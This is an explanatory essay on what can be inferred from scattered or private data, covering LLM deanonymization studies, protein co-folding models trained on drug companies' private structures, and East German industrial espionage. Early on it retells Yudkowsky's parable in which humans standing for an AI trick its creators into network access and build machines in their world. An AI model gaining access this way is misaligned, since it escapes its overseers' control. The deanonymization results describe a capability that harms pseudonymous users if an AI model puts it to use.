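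In a related privacy case in 1989, the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could refuse to release a private person's compiled criminal record, even though courthouses around the country held many of the same entries in public files. The Court wrote of the "practical obscurity" of scattered records that few people would take the trouble to collect. That obscurity protects people only while the records are hard to collect and compare.

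### How much a better reasoner could extract

The Yale group had about ten weeks and the Livermore physicists had about three years. In his story "That Alien Message" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines what people could do with more ability and much more time. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4.2 million bits, and does not resume for ten years.

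Scientists spend those ten years on the message, and some come to suspect it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The next picture confirms this, and later ones help them work out the physics of the senders' universe. Over far longer periods, people infer the aliens' psychology, trick them into granting access to their computer network, and use it to build machines in the aliens' world. For the aliens, who live much more slowly, only three days have passed since they began speaking to humanity. The humans in the story stand for an AI system and the aliens for the people who built it.

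Yudkowsky concludes that humans use a tiny part of the information that reaches them. In his best-known example, a superintelligence watches a webcam video of a falling apple. He thinks it would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data cannot, on average, remove more than half of the remaining probability, that repeating a message adds nothing, and that data unrelated to a question carry no information about it. But he argues that these limits lie far above anything people have achieved.

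Existing programs offer the argument modest support. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers programs at Cornell and elsewhere that inferred simple scientific laws from data, and argues that if such programs can already do simple inference far better than people, a superintelligence is more likely to manage the hard cases.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* that the webcam frames fit too many theories. The frames show objects speeding up as they fall, which could mean that masses attract one another, that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation even looks unlikely from the frames alone, because it requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier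 than anything in view.

Longer observation would not help much, because the apples' pull on each other is so weak. By titotal's figures, a gentle breeze pushes an apple roughly ten billion times harder than another apple half a metre away pulls it. The physicist Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects on Earth in the 1790s, but he had to build special apparatus and shield it from the wind. In titotal's view, intelligence cannot replace that sort of experiment. To make the point, titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed near the end that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

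Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the data fit several hypotheses and cannot single one out. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, several readers answered that a good reasoner would also prefer simple hypotheses, and that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics. titotal granted that this was defensible for someone who already knew what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but not for a machine that had seen three frames. One of Yudkowsky's defenders did not defend the three-frame claim and thought it might be an overstatement.

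A preference for simplicity helps in discovering laws of nature, which seem to be fairly simple, but it helps less in predicting someone's choice. Suppose an army will attack on one of eight dates, and an outsider has no reason to think one likelier than another. Each date has a probability of 1/8. If the outsider then learns that the attack must come before a river floods, which rules out the last four dates, each remaining date has a probability of 1/4. None of these dates is simpler than the others, so a competent analyst who accounts for the flood has a 1/4 chance of guessing correctly, and a superintelligence with only this clue could not do better.

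Information theory measures such clues in bits. A clue that halves the possibilities supplies one bit, so identifying one date among eight takes three bits (2³ = 8). The flood supplies one bit, and two more independent one-bit clues would identify the date. Ten newspapers repeating the news about the flood would add no further information.

Real clues are often weaker than this. Suppose the outsider instead sees fuel convoys, which have an 80% chance of being on the road if the attack is coming on one of the first four dates and a 20% chance if it is coming on one of the last four. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, each early date now has a 20% chance of being the right one and each late date 5%. The uncertainty has fallen from 3 bits to about 2.7, and the outsider's best guess is right one time in five.

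Yudkowsky's argument still matters because a better reasoner may find clues where others see noise. The general's laundry bills, for example, might predict the date. So the dispute is largely about how many independent clues the available data contain, which depends on the secret. One commenter under titotal's post drew a comparison with astronomy. Astronomers can work out what a distant star is made of from its faint light, but they cannot locate a particular island on one of its planets. The star's composition follows from physics they have already tested on Earth, while the island could be almost anywhere. A defender can also act without knowing the exact date, since ruling out four of eight dates halves the time troops must stay on alert.

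### What language models infer

Language models pick up clues that most readers would miss. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commenter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that the commenter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

To measure this ability, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. They tested nine models on eight personal attributes, including location, age, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was correct 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%), where a random guess would be right about half the time, and worst on income (62.5%). Its 86% on location is more impressive, because it had to name the place without a list of options.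 Removing explicit references to places and other personal details from the comments reduced its accuracy on location only to about 55%.

However, the researchers had no confirmed facts about these users, so they read the profiles themselves and recorded what they inferred, often with the help of forum names and search engines that the models did not have. They kept only the answers they were at least "quite certain" of. GPT-4's score therefore measures how often it agreed with careful human readers, and a mistake they shared counted as a success. The models still cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and took about a 240th of the time.

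In those tests the comments were in the model's context. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) studied whether a model can also combine clues from separate training documents. The motivating case was a developer who removes a dangerous fact from a training corpus but leaves indirect evidence of it in many documents.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements that referred to Paris only as "City 50337" and gave its distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They then asked the model which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there. The model could identify the city as Paris, even though the questions included no distances.

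To rule out lucky guessing, the researchers compared the model's answers with its answers to the same question about the other invented cities. The model consistently beat this baseline, and it also beat the baselines on four other tasks, such as working out whether a coin was biased from a record of individual tosses. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the researchers call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the mathematical functions they tried.

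The model was trained on 5,045 examples for each of the five invented cities, though a few accurate distances are enough to locate a point on a map. The experiment therefore shows that training can combine scattered clues that together determine an answer. It is weak evidence that training can do the same for secrets when public text contains only three or four clues among billions of unrelated pages. Real text also includes false clues. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses experiments in which models learned more from sources that their later training data confirmed than from sources that it contradicted, so training may filter out some false clues.

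The largest recent test concerns people who write under pseudonyms. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, wanted to know whether models could find out who these people are, at a price that would make it practical to try on everyone. They report two measures. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all the people in the test whom it correctly identifies. (Kent's 90 percent was a guess at precision, and Truman turned it into something like recall.)

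One experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model stripped names, links and other direct identifiers from a description of each user, and a second model with web access tried to identify the user. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, named the wrong person in 25 cases and declined to answer in 86. (These counts leave one user unaccounted for.) Thus, 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

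For a larger comparison, they gave the system 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it look for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their baseline was an adaptation of a well-known method from before language models, which had matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They also tested a simple search that ranked accounts by how similar their descriptions were. The table gives recall at two levels of precision:

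| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With a reasoning model, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With a reasoning model, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Picking one of the eight attack dates takes three bits of information, while picking one account out of 89,000 takes between 16 and 17. People evidently reveal that much when they chat for years about their jobs, cities and programming languages.

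These results give some support to both sides of the argument about Yudkowsky's apple. When the model reasoned for longer about the same evidence, it identified noticeably more people at 99% precision, so better reasoning did extract more from fixed data, but it gained nothing at 90% precision. The amount of evidence mattered a great deal in another experiment, where Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and more specialised ones, then tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. One shared film usually fits many people, and recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places, compared with 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

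Recall would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers acknowledge that people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are probably not trying hard to stay anonymous. They expect the rate of wrong answers to carry over to other users better than recall does, which is plausible but untested. Every LinkedIn profile in the comparison also had a matching account in the pool, whereas a real investigator often cannot know whether a match exists.

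Lermen and colleagues examined that problem with separate Reddit data. They calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their system would still identify at least 9% of the users with a match at 90% precision. This is hard to establish from their data, because that precision would require the system to give a wrong name to no more than about one in a million users without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such users.

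They also tried the method on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the researchers picked 33 who had talked about their past research. The model gave names for 11 of them. After checking by hand, they judged nine of the names right and two wrong, though they could not be certain. An earlier study by Li had identified six of 24 scientists from the same collection.

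These results come from older models, so current ones may well do better. Their success still depends heavily on what the writer leaves in the text. Nyffenegger and colleagues, cited by Lermen and colleagues, found that models could often identify the subjects of Wikipedia articles but struggled with anonymized court decisions.

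## Drug companies' unpublished protein structures

The Yale group and the Livermore physicists had only public material, so their results don't show how much the secret files would have helped. In 2026 five pharmaceutical companies measured the effect of private data fairly directly. They took an AI model trained on public data, trained it further on thousands of their own unpublished results, and compared its accuracy before and after.

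### How a drug fits a protein

Nearly all modern drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, often with pockets where a smaller molecule, called a ligand, can lodge. If chemists know exactly how a ligand sits in its pocket, they can see where there is room for a few more atoms and change the ligand so that it binds more tightly.

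Laboratories usually find these arrangements by X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein with the ligand inside and work out where the atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays. This is slow and sometimes fails. A co-folding model instead takes the protein's amino-acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and predicts the positions of the atoms in both.

The best-known co-folding model is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in 2024. OpenFold3 is an open-source counterpart from the OpenFold project, led by Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. Drug companies help pay for the project because they don't want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

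Co-folding models, which learn from measured structures rather than prose, have the same kind of gap in their training data as language models. Their main public source is the Protein Data Bank (PDB), an archive of more than 240,000 experimentally determined structures. Only about 10,600 of these (4.4%) contain an approved or investigational drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, an overview by Apheris, the Berlin company that organised the five-company project. About 3,000 of the 10,600 were added after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff, so its developers had roughly 7,600 to work with.

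Drug companies have many more structures in their own files. Industry insiders estimate that these may outnumber the whole PDB, according to *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). Nobody outside the companies can check this estimate. Companies keep the structures private because each one can show which protein a company is working on and what molecule it is trying.

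The shortage is easy to miss in published test scores. On PoseBusters, a public benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the right position. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.) But Walters points out in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* that all these methods are less accurate when the pocket and the ligand are unlike those in the training data. In 2025, researchers in Basel altered protein-ligand complexes in ways that should have affected how the ligand binds, but the models' predictions hardly changed. The models seem to have memorised many arrangements without learning much of the physics behind them.

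### How federated learning works

The obvious remedy would be to put every company's structures on one server and train a model there. No company wants to give its rivals that much information. Federated learning avoids this by sending the model to the data. In the five-company project it worked as follows:

1. Every company receives an identical copy of the model.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own structures, inside its own computer network. One turn consists of ten adjustments to the parameters, and each adjustment draws on eight batches of examples.
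3. Each company sends its update to a central computer. The update is about 2 gigabytes of numbers and contains no structures.
4. The central computer averages the updates and sends the result back to everyone, and the next round begins.

Suppose one of the model's parameters starts a round at 0.40. After training locally, the five companies have moved it to 0.42, 0.46, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.40. The average is 0.42, so all five start the next round from there. The central computer does the same for every other parameter, and over hundreds of rounds the shared model picks up patterns from all five collections. (Some systems give more weight to participants with more data.)

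No round can finish until the slowest company does. In Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, the organisers calculate that one company taking 24 seconds longer than the others per round adds 40 minutes over 100 rounds. The project used 80 high-end graphics processors for almost a month.

Preparing the data was harder than training on it, according to 网易. The companies had stored their structures in different formats with different naming rules, and nobody was allowed to look at all the files to fix the inconsistencies. The companies also had to set aside structures for testing without seeing what the others were training on. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, a paper from an earlier project, explains that companies can't compare lists because even the fact that two of them are working on similar molecules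 is commercially sensitive. Instead, they have to agree on a rule for dividing the data, which each company applies on its own.

Averaging could in principle lose something that training on a single pool of data would keep. Apheris tested this with OpenFold3 and another model, Boltz-1, and found that federated training could match centralised training if set up properly. However, Apheris divided the data evenly between the simulated participants, which is an easier case than five companies that study different diseases.

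Secrets could also leak through the model's parameters. The project's team tried to reconstruct training structures from the finished model and, separately, to tell whether a given structure had been in the training data, but found no usable leak either way. The team adds that an attacker would need a compound's complete experimental structure to confirm that it was in the training data, and so would learn very little. These results are reassuring, but they would be stronger evidence if the failed attacks had come from a motivated rival rather than the people who built the system.

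### What the private structures added

The companies were AbbVie, Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda. They took OpenFold3 Preview 2, which was trained on public data, and fine-tuned it on 20,167 private structures. According to Apheris, this roughly tripled the number of drug-related structures available for training. The companies named the new model AISB-1-Fed, after the AI Structural Biology network they belong to. *Nature* reported the results on 14 September 2026.

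The companies tested it on 1,056 further private structures that they had kept out of the training data. They used two measures.

The interface measure (lDDT-PLI) checks how well a prediction reproduces the contacts between ligand and protein. Software lists the distances between the ligand's atoms and nearby protein atoms in the real structure, counts how many the prediction reproduces at each of four tolerances, from 0.5 to 4 Å, and averages the results. A perfect prediction scores 1, and the project counted 0.8 or more as high quality.

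The pose measure (BiSyRMSD) concerns the ligand's position. Software lines up the predicted pocket with the real one and measures how far each of the ligand's n atoms is from its true place. If those distances are d₁ to dₙ, the error is

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

and the project counted 2 Å or less as correct. Squaring makes large errors count for more. If three atoms of a four-atom ligand are each 1 Å out and the fourth is 3 Å out, the error is 1.7 Å and the prediction passes. If the fourth is 4 Å out, the error is 2.2 Å and it fails.

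In *AlphaFold is running out of data so drug firms are building their own version*, Apheris gives the scores for OpenFold3 before and after the fine-tuning. 网易 adds those for Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the comparison:

| Model | Training data | High-quality interface | Correct pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 Preview 2 | Public | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | Public | 40.9% | 36.5% |
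| AISB-1-Fed | Public, plus 20,167 private structures | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The joint model therefore got about 174 more interfaces right than the model it started from. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though structures from the same research project tend to resemble one another. Apheris advertises a lead of 11 points over the best public model on both measures. The table shows a lead of 11.2 points for interfaces but 10.3 for poses, and Apheris's own chart also shows 10 for poses.

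To check whether the gain came from newer public data in the PDB rather than from the companies' private structures, the team trained a control model from the same starting point on only public structures, up to November 2025. 网易 reports that the control did clearly worse than AISB-1-Fed. This is the project's best evidence that the private structures made the difference.

Predictions of how proteins attach to each other also improved unexpectedly, without anyone trying to improve them. On the 443 test complexes made of several protein chains, the share of high-quality predictions rose from about 40% for the public reference model to 62.6%.

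Even so, the joint model put the ligand in the wrong place more than half the time. Its results would also look worse by a stricter standard that some researchers use. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), for example, counts a prediction as a success only if it passes both tests, and no more than 46.8% of AISB-1-Fed's predictions can have done so.

### What rivals' data is worth

An earlier project, MELLODDY, had a much less impressive result. Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies used federated learning to train a model that predicts whether a compound will affect a given biological target, and how strongly. They had far more data than the five companies did. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements covering over 21 million compounds. Yet the project improved the two main scores by only about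 4% and 2%.

The 4% refers to sorting active compounds from inactive ones. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of compounds labelled "active" that really are active, and recall is the share of all active compounds that the model finds. Raising one usually lowers the other, and the area summarises how well a model does across these trade-offs. A perfect model scores 1. The companies' own models already scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

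The 2% refers to predicting the strength of the effect, which is scored by R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. A perfect score is again 1, and the companies' own models scored between 0.3 and 0.4.

The percentages are what MELLODDY called the "relative improvement of proximity to perfection", the part of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the joint model covered:

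improvement = (joint score − company's own score) / (1 − company's own score)

If a company's own model scored 0.70 for sorting compounds, it was 0.30 short of a perfect score. The joint model would close 4% of that gap, or 0.012, raising the score to about 0.71. For predicting strength, an R² of 0.35 would rise to about 0.36.

MELLODDY did better on a third measure, conformal efficiency, which rose by a median of 12%. In conformal prediction, a model gives a definite answer only when it can do so within a chosen error rate, and efficiency is the share of compounds that get one. Pooling seems to have helped more by widening the range of chemistry the model could handle than by making it more accurate on familiar compounds.

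By the same formula, AISB-1-Fed covered about 25% of the distance between the public OpenFold3 and a perfect score on both of its measures. This figure and MELLODDY's 4% and 2% can't be directly compared to judge how effective federated learning has become, because the two projects used different baselines. AISB compared a model trained on private data with one trained without any. In MELLODDY, each company compared the joint model with a model already trained on its own private data, so the 4% and 2% measure what it gained from its rivals' data.

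The comparable figure for AISB would be the joint model's lead over the models each company fine-tuned alone. Apheris says the joint model beat all of them, but its overview doesn't give the margin, so it's unclear how much of the 16.5-point rise in good interfaces a company could have achieved by itself.

There are reasons to expect a larger margin than in MELLODDY. NetEase credits AISB's success to a better base model, more mature engineering and improved federated learning methods. The amount of data per company probably also matters. The ten MELLODDY companies contributed an average of 260 million measurements each, while the five AISB companies contributed only about 4,000 structures each. A company that already has 260 million examples is likely to learn less from additional data than one that has 4,000.

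### Doubts about the test

The AISB result comes mostly from people with a stake in it. Apheris organised the project and sells software for running and fine-tuning such models. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the work had not been peer reviewed, and independent researchers cannot freely test the model. The companies have not tried it on a public benchmark either, so outsiders have to take the central numbers on trust. None of this suggests that the numbers are wrong, and five large companies that plan to rely on the model have little reason to deceive themselves about how well it works.

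A more specific worry is that the test structures came from the same companies as the training structures. The companies chose test projects that were unlikely to appear in one another's training data, which makes it less likely that the model trained on a rival's structure of the same protein. This does less to prevent similarity between a company's own test and training structures, because its chemists tend to return to the same families of molecules. No one could compare all the structures to measure their similarity.

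Training on a few structures similar to the test cases can greatly improve a model's predictions. Apheris showed this with the enzyme PDE10A by fine-tuning a model on just ten carefully chosen structures. For one class of compounds, predictions across 17 test cases went from unreliable to plausible. If 20,167 structures include a few close relatives of each test case, the model could improve a great deal without learning much general chemistry.

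A drug company's next compound will probably resemble its last one, so a test on the company's own projects is a fair measure of how useful the data is to that company, but a poor measure of how well the model would do on a protein that no member has worked on. Both public models also did badly on the private structures, which suggests that these structures differ from those in the PDB.

The comparison also left out some of the newest models, which developers have been improving without the five companies' data. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a tool that it said was much more accurate than AlphaFold 3. Its director of machine learning told Callaway (2026), a reporter at *Nature*, that the company uses public and synthetic data and tries to license more. Gabriele Corso, who helped create Boltz-2, doubted that proprietary data had been essential, because his team was making large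 gains with public data.

After the AISB result, Corso said that his company had also seen clear improvements when it fine-tuned models on drug companies' structures. His two remarks are compatible if better methods improve a model before fine-tuning and private data then improves it further. Repeating the AISB experiment with the strongest current model would show whether the gain shrinks.

### Replacing the hidden data with new experiments

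How a molecule sits in a protein is an objective secret, so anyone with a sample of each can try to measure it again. Some researchers think making such measurements would be a better use of effort than federated learning. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca suggests that companies might do better to "get together to generate data and put it in the public domain". AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium, which is producing public data on how proteins interact with billions of small molecules.

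OpenBind is the most direct attempt to fill the gap in the PDB. The British government launched it in June 2025, and Diamond Light Source, the national synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays), leads it. OpenBind aims to publish more than 500,000 protein-ligand structures within five years, or about 100,000 a year. At that rate, it would take under three months to match the number of AISB's private training structures.

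OpenBind is still far below that pace. In August 2026, fourteen months after its launch, it released its first 717 structures, 0.14% of the target. It hopes that other facilities will join in. The variety of the structures also matters. All 717 concern either FatA, a plant enzyme, or the enzymes that dengue and Zika viruses use to copy their genes (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). The five companies' structures come from drug programmes across their whole businesses.

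OpenBind released a model at the same time, OpenBind-0, but it doesn't show what the new data can do. The developers built it on OpenFold3 and trained it on the PDB, then used the 717 structures to test it and other models. Its success rate depended heavily on the protein, even when the developers let it make 25 attempts and counted the best one:

| Protein | At least one of 25 predictions correct |
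|---|---|
| Protease of enterovirus A71 | 92.2% |
| FatA | 28.2% |

OpenFold3 Preview 2 had a 14.5% success rate on FatA, which OpenBind-0 roughly doubled without any company's secret data. ByteDance's Protenix did better still, at 39.4%. On the viral copying enzymes, the co-folding models stayed below 8%. These proteins are flexible and unlike anything in the training data, and the models often failed even to find the right pocket.

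The developers also fine-tuned models on structures of the same proteins bound to fragments, very small molecules that chemists use as starting points. This helped much more with some proteins than with others, so half a million public structures might not close the gap, and private ones might not either.

Better methods may reduce the amount of data needed. Genesis (2026), which develops the co-folding model Pearl, says that Pearl got 85% of ligands right in a test on OpenBind's data, compared with 76% for a fine-tuned OpenFold3. Genesis was testing its own product, and it had given Pearl experimental information about which amino acids lined the binding pocket. Still, a few well-chosen measurements might partly replace a large archive.

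The companies have more than structures to contribute. Four of them, including AstraZeneca, have started a second project, AISB Bind, to train a model that predicts how tightly molecules bind to their targets. They expect to finish it in early 2027. According to the press release *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind*, they will use the results of large screening campaigns as well as structures. Most of the molecules tested in such a campaign don't bind. Scientists seldom publish these negative results, but a model needs them to learn to distinguish molecules that bind from those that don't. A public laboratory could repeat the screens, but this would be expensive.

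For now, the companies that supplied the data keep most of the benefit. Under AISB's contracts, the participating members own the model's weights (its parameters), so a university or rival that wants the same accuracy has to find it elsewhere. Eli Lilly has been somewhat more generous. Its TuneLab platform, launched in September 2025, lets small biotechnology companies use 18 models for free if they contribute data in return. The models were trained on data that Lilly values at a billion dollars.

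New experiments cannot replace all of the hidden data, however good they become. OpenBind can measure how a protein binds a molecule only if it has the molecule, so it cannot measure a compound that AbbVie's chemists have invented and kept secret. X-ray experiments also cannot show which compounds AbbVie has decided to develop.

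## Industrial secrets stolen by East Germany

The five drug companies agreed to share the benefit of their secrets, but rivals can also steal secrets. Outsiders can seldom find out how much the theft helped, because intelligence services rarely let economists see their records. East Germany is an exception because its foreign intelligence service logged the technical information that its informants in the West sent home, and by luck the log survived the upheaval after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989.

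*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this log to estimate how much two decades of theft helped East German industry. It concludes that without the theft, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Even with the stolen secrets, East German industry remained far behind West Germany's.

### What the informants sent home

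The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, ran the programme, partly to get around a Western trade embargo on advanced technology. Most of its informants in West Germany were salaried employees, often mid-ranking engineers. East German state firms told the Stasi what they wanted. According to *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024), some firms had an on-site Stasi office that collected suggestions from senior employees about which Western technologies to look for.

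The log lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while an informant code-named Froebel at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. For each item, Stasi evaluators recorded the date, the source and a few keywords, then passed the material to firms and research institutes that might use it.

Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to at least one of 16 industrial sectors. If an item was tagged "microelectronics", "electrochemistry" and "crystal growing", for example, they counted it once for electronics and once for chemicals. About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics. This method measures only the number of items, so a price list counts as much as a complete chip design.

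### The estimating equation

Glitz and Meyersson measured total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. For each sector they calculated the gap G, the natural logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. If the West German sector is three times as productive, G is ln 3, or about 1.10. They then tested whether G shrank more over three years when a sector had received more reports in the three years before:

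G(j, t+3) − G(j, t) = ρ·I(j, t) + η·P(j, t) − θ·G(j, t) + λ(j) + π(t) + ε(j, t)

Here j is the sector and t the year, and the other terms are:

- I is the number of reports received over the previous three years, per million euros of the East German sector's output.
- P is West German patent applications minus East German ones, also per million euros of output. It stands in for research spending, for which no consistent figures exist.
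- G(j, t) is the gap at the start, because sectors that are far behind tend to catch up faster anyway.
- λ is a constant for each sector, π is a constant for each period, and ε is everything the equation leaves out.

The key number, ρ, is negative if more spying went with a shrinking gap. Because each sector has its own constant λ, the estimate comes from comparing electronics in some years with electronics in others, rather than with textiles.

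In the published paper, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of reports reduced G by 0.073. A West German sector that had been 3 times as productive as its East German counterpart would then be about 2.8 times as productive. But one standard deviation is about 1.4 reports per million euros, and most of that variation is between sectors, with much less within any single sector. Even in rubber and plastics, where the flow fluctuated most, the standard deviation was just under 1, so a typical change within a sector changed G by less than 0.073.

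### Whether the theft caused the gains

The reports could coincide with a shrinking gap without having caused it. If East German planners foresaw that their machine builders were about to catch up and sent more spies into that field, the reports would arrive just before a gain that was coming anyway. The opposite error is also possible. When a West German industry invents a great deal, it pulls ahead and also has more for informants to steal, which would hide the benefit of spying.

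Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the flow of reports that the Stasi had probably not planned, a method called instrumental variables. One version predicts the flow from the positions that informants already held in 1970. An engineer working under cover in a chemical company could not easily move to an electronics company when the Stasi's priorities changed. The other uses the loss of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired or changed jobs.

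Both versions gave larger effects than the ordinary estimate. In Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper of the same title, ρ was −0.049 in the ordinary estimate, −0.066 with the 1970 informants and −0.121 with the departures. The differences were within statistical error, so Glitz and Meyersson relied on the ordinary estimate.

The departures are the less convincing of the two. If West German counterintelligence had caught more informants in industries that were about to pull ahead, this method would exaggerate the value of spying. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that it had. But in the published appendix, when they measured changes over one year instead of three, the departures gave the opposite result, with more spying followed by a wider gap. Departures predicted the flow of reports poorly over such short periods, so the reversal is weak evidence against their conclusion, but it is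 a reason to treat the −0.121 with caution.

They also ran a placebo test. East Germany did not pass its stolen secrets to France or Japan, so the reports should not have helped those countries catch up with West Germany. Across 18 Western countries, only Luxembourg showed an effect at the 10% significance level, and it was in the opposite direction from East Germany's. With 18 tests, one or two such results are likely by chance. The estimate for all the countries together was −0.015, compared with −0.038 for East Germany on the same measure. The test is reassuring but not decisive, because the margin of error around −0.015 is wide enough to include −0.038.

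A more basic difficulty is that the data cover only 16 sectors. In the published appendix, a statistical test designed for small numbers of groups gives a p-value of 0.125 when productivity is measured as output per worker. If spying had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about one time in eight. The result for total factor productivity is stronger, with a p-value of 0.010 on the same test in the 2017 version. Overall, the stolen information probably helped, but how much is very uncertain.

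### How much it was worth

The estimate grew as Glitz and Meyersson revised their work. In 2017 they calculated that without espionage the ratio of West German to East German productivity would have been about 6.3% larger. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* gives 9.5%, from a later draft. The published figure of 13.3% is for the inverse ratio, East to West, and is equivalent to about 15% on the earlier scale. Every version used the same Stasi log, so the rise from 6% to 15% must come from other choices in the analysis, such as how to measure each sector's capital. The published figure is the most suitable single estimate, but it is less precise than its decimal place suggests.

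*Stealing trade secrets* (American Economic Association, 2020) estimates that the espionage was worth roughly 10 billion euros a year to East Germany. The costs appear to have been much lower. The last head of East German foreign intelligence told a parliamentary committee that its operational budget in the late 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year. He may have left a lot out, but the programme would have lost money only if he had omitted almost all of its costs.

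Most of the benefit seems to have come from a few reports. From 1980 the Stasi graded some of its material from one to five, and only 2.8% of graded items received the top grade, "very valuable". In the 2017 version, one extra report of that grade had more than 70 times the effect of an average report. Oddly, reports graded "valuable" had no clear effect, while those the Stasi considered nearly worthless seemed to help. Perhaps the evaluators were poor judges, or perhaps the data cannot support so fine a breakdown. Either way, the result for the top grade is large enough to take seriously.

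### Less research at home

East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the 2017 version of the paper, each additional report per million euros of output was associated with 0.115 fewer patent applications per million euros, compared with an average of 0.313. West German patenting did not change. The Stasi counted the reduced need for research as a benefit of espionage, and estimated that it had saved the country about 75 million marks.

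Some of the fall may not reflect less research, because a patent application has to describe something new, and an engineer who has spent three years adapting a stolen IBM design has nothing to file. Still, the historian Kristie Macrakis had already concluded from the Stasi's files that East Germany's own innovation suffered as it put more resources into stealing technology. She also thought that the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs.

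Espionage raised East Germany's productivity even after accounting for the domestic research it displaced. Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany without spies, once with domestic patenting recovering and once without. The recovery made up for only about a quarter of the productivity lost without espionage. Espionage therefore helped a country that was behind, but it could not put that country ahead, since a country can only steal what others have already invented. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as saying, "It's not a strategy to become a world leader."

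### Why the gap remained

In the 2017 figures, East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989. If the published estimate is right and espionage raised that level by 15%, the figure would have been about 30% without it, so spying helped close about 5 points of a 70-point gap.

In electronics, where the Stasi tried hardest, the productivity gap widened as East Germany copied an industry that kept advancing. According to the 2017 version, West German electronics firms were 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Without espionage, the 1989 figure would have been 6.6.

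The 1-megabit memory chip shows how long the copying could take. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the chip. Informants delivered information on how to manufacture highly integrated circuits in May 1988, a memory chip in June and the chip technology in September, almost two years after the request. Even then, the Stasi recorded the request as only partly fulfilled. Earlier projects had gone better, and by 1973 the state firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year after engineers had taken apart machines such as the IBM 360.

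Stolen information also did less for the sectors that were furthest behind. In 2017 Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the gap at the start:

| East Germany's starting position | Change in G for each extra report per million euros |
|---|---|
| Closest to West Germany | −0.388 |
| Second closest | −0.128 |
| Third closest | −0.065 |
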